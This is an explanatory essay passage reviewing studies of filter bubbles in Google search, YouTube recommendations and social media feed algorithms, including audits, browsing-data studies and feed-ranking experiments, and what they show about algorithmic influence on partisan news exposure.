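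If DuckDuckGo is right, the April paper's method has a serious flaw, because comparing one personalized page with another misses whatever personalization they share. At the extreme, Google could put everyone in a perfect filter bubble and the extension would record a personalization score of 0. Robertson and colleagues acknowledged that they relied on incognito mode and that it was unclear exactly what Google's promise about cookies meant.

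DuckDuckGo's numbers don't show that this happened, though. One person's two windows also share a location and an internet connection, and that person opened them only minutes apart. Two strangers started at roughly the same time, but from different locations and connections. Their pages would differ more than one person's two pages even if Google knew nothing about either stranger.

The November paper partly avoids the incognito problem, because the lean of Democrats' and Republicans' pages can be compared without an incognito window. If Google had recognized people in private mode and tailored results to their party, the lean of their pages should have differed. The 2013 tests also didn't use incognito mode as a control, and they showed no effect of search history. The incognito problem therefore weakens the April paper's claim that personalization was low much more than it weakens Wilson's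 claim about partisanship.

Haim, Graefe and Brosius reached a similar conclusion about Google News in a German study, *Burst of the Filter Bubble?* (2018). They tested personalization that users had requested and personalization based on their behavior, and looked at the variety of topics and news outlets. Apart from small effects of behavior on the variety of content, they found no support for the filter bubble. However, Google News showed some outlets much more, and others much less, than might be expected. None of the three worked with Wilson's group, so the study is independent evidence, but German news is less divided along party lines than American news.

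### Who took part, and what they searched for

Wilson's sample was small and leaned left. The 187 participants were 32 years old on average, half were liberal, and 47% were Democrats. Only 22%, or about 41 people, had a positive opinion of Trump, whose national approval averaged 42.3% at the time. If Google had personalized results mainly for committed conservatives, the researchers would have had few chances to notice.

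The 21 search terms were also narrow. They covered politicians, parties, ideologies, countries and the inauguration, but no policy issues such as abortion or gun control, and 14 were single words. A broad term like "Republican" probably also gives Google less information than the searches people make when they already have a view. *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024) describes narrow queries as a common weakness of political audits, whose queries are mostly designed to catch bias about candidates or issues and so miss other things voters want to know.

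Someone worried about immigration might search for "illegal immigrant crime", while someone else searches for "immigrant rights". Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020) studied this in *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections*, using queries from partisans. People with different ideologies used different search terms, but Google returned very similar results, which the researchers called a "mainstreaming effect". The choice of search terms is therefore a less serious problem for the 2018 papers than it might seem. The study did not examine what people search for and click on in everyday life, which Wilson's group recorded for its 2023 study.

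## What leads people to partisan content, the algorithm or their own choices?

The researchers chose the search terms for their 2018 papers, but in their next study they let people search as they normally would. That study, *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2023), combined a survey with a browser extension that saved the Google results each volunteer saw and the websites they visited. The researchers collected data from October to December 2018, around the midterm elections, and from April to December 2020, around the presidential election.

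According to Rutgers' *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?*, 1,021 people installed the extension, but the search data come from fewer of them. Stening gives the published totals as 275 people and 102,114 results pages in 2018, and 418 people and 226,035 results pages in 2020.

### What people saw, clicked and visited

The researchers measured which links Google showed each person (exposure), which of those links the person visited within a minute of seeing them (follows), and every site the person visited, whether or not they got there through Google (engagement). The team kept only the news sites and gave each one its partisan audience score from the November 2018 paper.

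They then compared people who called themselves strong Democrats with people who called themselves strong Republicans. The gaps between the two groups' average scores come from the preprint, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*:

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: links Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
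| Follows: links people clicked | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Engagement: all sites visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

On this scale Fox News scores 0.608 and Breitbart, which is further right, scores 0.742. That difference of 0.134 is the same size as the engagement gap in 2020. The exposure gap that year was only a little larger than the 0.026 difference between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*.

These are gaps between averages. The 2018 exposure gap is as large as it would be if two people were shown the same news, except that one link in 20 went to MSNBC (-0.624) for one of them and to Fox News for the other. To produce the 2018 engagement gap, one visit in six would have to differ in this way. Strong partisans therefore differed much more in what they read than in what Google showed them, but on average they were still far from reading entirely different news.

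The researchers also looked at unreliable news, which they defined using two lists of sites with poor editorial standards. In the first version of the preprint, such sites made up 2.1% of the news in people's search results in 2018 and 0.77% in 2020. They made up a larger share of the news people visited, at 3.6% in 2018 and 2.1% in 2020. In 2020, 11.7% of participants made 90% of the visits to unreliable news.

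Strong Republicans visited more unreliable news than strong Democrats in both 2018 and 2020. They also saw more of it in their search results in 2018, after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, but not in 2020. That is probably why the published paper calls the relationship between politics and exposure inconsistent.

Yotam Shmargad, a computational social scientist who didn't work on the study, pointed out in Scientific American's *People, Not Google's Algorithm, Create Their Own Partisan 'Bubbles' Online* that people aged 65 and over got slightly more right-leaning results whatever their party. He thought this might be algorithmic bias, though older people may also search for different things.

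### Does this show that users choose?

In the first version of their preprint, Robertson and colleagues wrote that the exposure gap indicated "a weak filter bubble effect". In a later version, they found a gap of the same size but suggested that there was no filter bubble, and attributed most of the gap to the words people had searched for.

Adjusting for the search term is reasonable, because if a Republican searches for "border crisis" and a Democrat searches for "family separation", Google will show them different links even if it knows nothing about either of them. But the adjustment treats the search term as entirely the user's choice, and Google has some influence over it through autocomplete, whose suggestions sometimes varied from person to person in the April 2018 audit. If Google suggested different searches to Democrats and Republicans, the adjustment would remove that influence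 from the results and attribute it to the user. The same applies when people search for something they learned about from earlier results. There is no evidence here that Google's suggestions differed by party, but if they did, this analysis would tend to hide it.

The engagement gap has a similar problem. Someone who reaches Breitbart through a Facebook post counts as having engaged with Breitbart, even though Facebook's algorithm may have shown them the post. The gap combines people's choices with the effects of every other platform they use. It also compares somewhat different groups, since in the first preprint 685 participants supplied browsing data for 2020 but 514 supplied search results.

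Follows are better evidence of choice, because people were picking from links that Google had just shown them. In 2020 the gap was 0.037 in the links they saw and 0.096 in the links they clicked. Robertson and colleagues could have based their conclusion on this comparison alone, though the contrast would have been smaller.

The researchers only observed people. They didn't randomly change anyone's results, so the study can't tell us how much partisan news people would have read if Google had ranked its links differently. It also has some blind spots:

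- The extension worked only on desktop computers, while many people now get their news on phones.
- It recorded only the first page of results.
- Every article on a site gets the same score. If Google had shown Republicans a *Washington Post* article praising Trump and Democrats one attacking him, the exposure gap would have been zero.

I expect the last of these to matter most for broad newspapers and least for sites like Breitbart, where most articles lean the same way.

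The researchers cautioned that Google's design may still be a problem, since even a little highly partisan or unreliable news can do harm. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author at Rutgers, told the university that the findings don't let platforms like Google "off the hook". In her view, Google shows this material about equally to people of different politics, and whether they read it depends largely on their own outlook.

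### YouTube recommendations

Wilson also co-wrote *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022), a study of whether YouTube leads people down "rabbit holes" toward extreme videos. He and his co-authors recorded what 1,181 Americans watched between July and December 2020 and what YouTube recommended to them. They used expert lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as David Duke's, and "alternative" ones, which give discredited views a sympathetic hearing. Joe Rogan's was the most prominent alternative channel.

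A visit counted as a rabbit hole only if the person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video, the video came from a more extreme type of channel than the one they were watching, and they didn't subscribe to any channel of that more extreme type. Only 3.0% of participants ever did this, and 1.0% ended up at an extremist channel. These percentages are weighted to resemble the US population. In his research statement, Wilson gives a count of just 30 people.

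Wilson also writes there that recommendations to such channels went "overwhelmingly" to people who already viewed and subscribed to them. But in the paper, people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel received 44.7% of the recommendations to extremist videos, so more than half went to everyone else. These subscribers were only about 3% of participants, though, so they received far more recommendations per person than the others did. The researchers may also have missed some subscriptions, because they could detect one only when a person watched a video from that channel.

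YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend fewer borderline videos. Chen and colleagues had no data from before the change, so they couldn't say whether rabbit holes used to be common. Some of the subscribers in 2020 might have found their channels through recommendations years earlier, in which case the researchers would have counted the result of an old recommendation as a personal preference. They acknowledged this and described their figures as a lower bound.

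### Why a social media feed may be different

When people search Google, they pick the subject by typing a query, and Google has to return something relevant to it, which limits how far it can tailor the page. A social media feed doesn't need a query, so the platform picks both the subject and the posts. It does this largely by predicting what will keep the user clicking and scrolling, and it can add posts from accounts they don't follow.

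Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome who studies echo chambers, praised the *Nature* study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023) but warned against applying it to platforms such as Twitter and Facebook. He thinks echo chambers come partly from people's own biases and partly from algorithms designed to keep users on the site.

Experiments can test this better than browsing records, because researchers can change the feeds of randomly chosen people. The early results seemed to support the view that algorithms matter little. Around the 2020 election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. In other experiments, they reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization.

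More recent experiments on X have found effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; revised version published in *Science*, 2025), 1,256 users installed an extension that reordered their feeds for a week in the summer of 2024. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behavior. The extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others.

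On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than a control group with an unchanged feed. People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than their own control group. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. In both cases, the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

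This experiment shows that ranking can affect how people feel, but the researchers designed the rankings themselves. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested the algorithm X was using. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks.

Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved their views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group past 5% of the others. For example, the switch made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no such effect. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two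 parties.

Gauthier and colleagues think the difference comes partly from the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those activists and kept following them afterward. Switching off the algorithm doesn't change whom people follow. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) raises the same problem with the Meta experiments, whose participants had spent years building their networks with the help of recommendations. Another possible explanation for the difference is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were unlike other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

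If the explanation about followed accounts is right, the algorithm's influence is harder to separate from people's choices than the Google study suggests. Following an activist is a choice, but some of these people wouldn't have made it without the algorithm. A study that only recorded whom they followed would have attributed those follows entirely to their preferences. The YouTube study could have made the same mistake with subscriptions.

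The X result isn't straightforward evidence of a filter bubble either. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts in Democrats' algorithmic feeds, against 5.4% in their chronological feeds, so in this respect the algorithm showed Democrats more of the other side. It did promote activists from each user's own side more strongly. But much of its influence came from pushing everyone in the same direction, which would be easy to miss when comparing Democrats' feeds with Republicans'. Gauthier and colleagues cite Wilson's November 2018 audit among the studies that found little evidence of filter bubbles, and don't dispute it.

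The largest of the recent experiments found a small effect on polarization. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. Some rankings promoted posts likely to appeal across party lines, and one added news from reliable outlets. Together they reduced polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees out of 100, which the researchers consider similar to what Piccardi and colleagues found. The rankings had no detectable effect on support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

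Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if a platform changed the ranking for everyone, because their extension couldn't alter feeds in phone apps and users' friends still saw the old rankings. An experiment on individuals can't test that. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) offers some support. It analyzed the debate as a whole and estimated, without a field experiment, that a chronological feed would have consistently reduced segregation between groups.

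Together, the experiments suggest that feed algorithms can change political attitudes, usually by a small amount. Wilson's findings about Google neither predict nor contradict this, because his group measured which links people saw and visited, while most of the feed experiments measured what people thought afterward.

### The National Internet Observatory

The National Internet Observatory, a volunteer panel that Wilson helps run, could fill some of the gaps in the *Nature* study. He launched it with the computer scientist David Choffnes and David Lazer, using $15.7 million from the National Science Foundation. It had about 400 participants in May 2023. The Observatory's *For Researchers* now lists about 10,000 in total since November 2022, with 2,000 to 3,000 active at a time.

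The Observatory offers academic researchers two main kinds of data. One covers which web pages people visit and for how long. The other covers Google and Bing searches, including the query, the results, the ads and any AI-written summary. Researchers can link the browsing data to participants' demographics. They must analyze all the data on a secure system at Northeastern.

According to the National Internet Observatory's *Join Today!*, volunteers can also join through an Android or iOS app, which should help with the lack of phone data. The Observatory plans to release data on mobile apps, social media and the use of generative AI. Because the panel runs continuously, researchers can check whether the 2018 and 2020 findings hold outside election seasons. They could also compare the AI summaries that Democrats and Republicans see, but they would need experiments to learn whether the summaries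 change anyone's mind.
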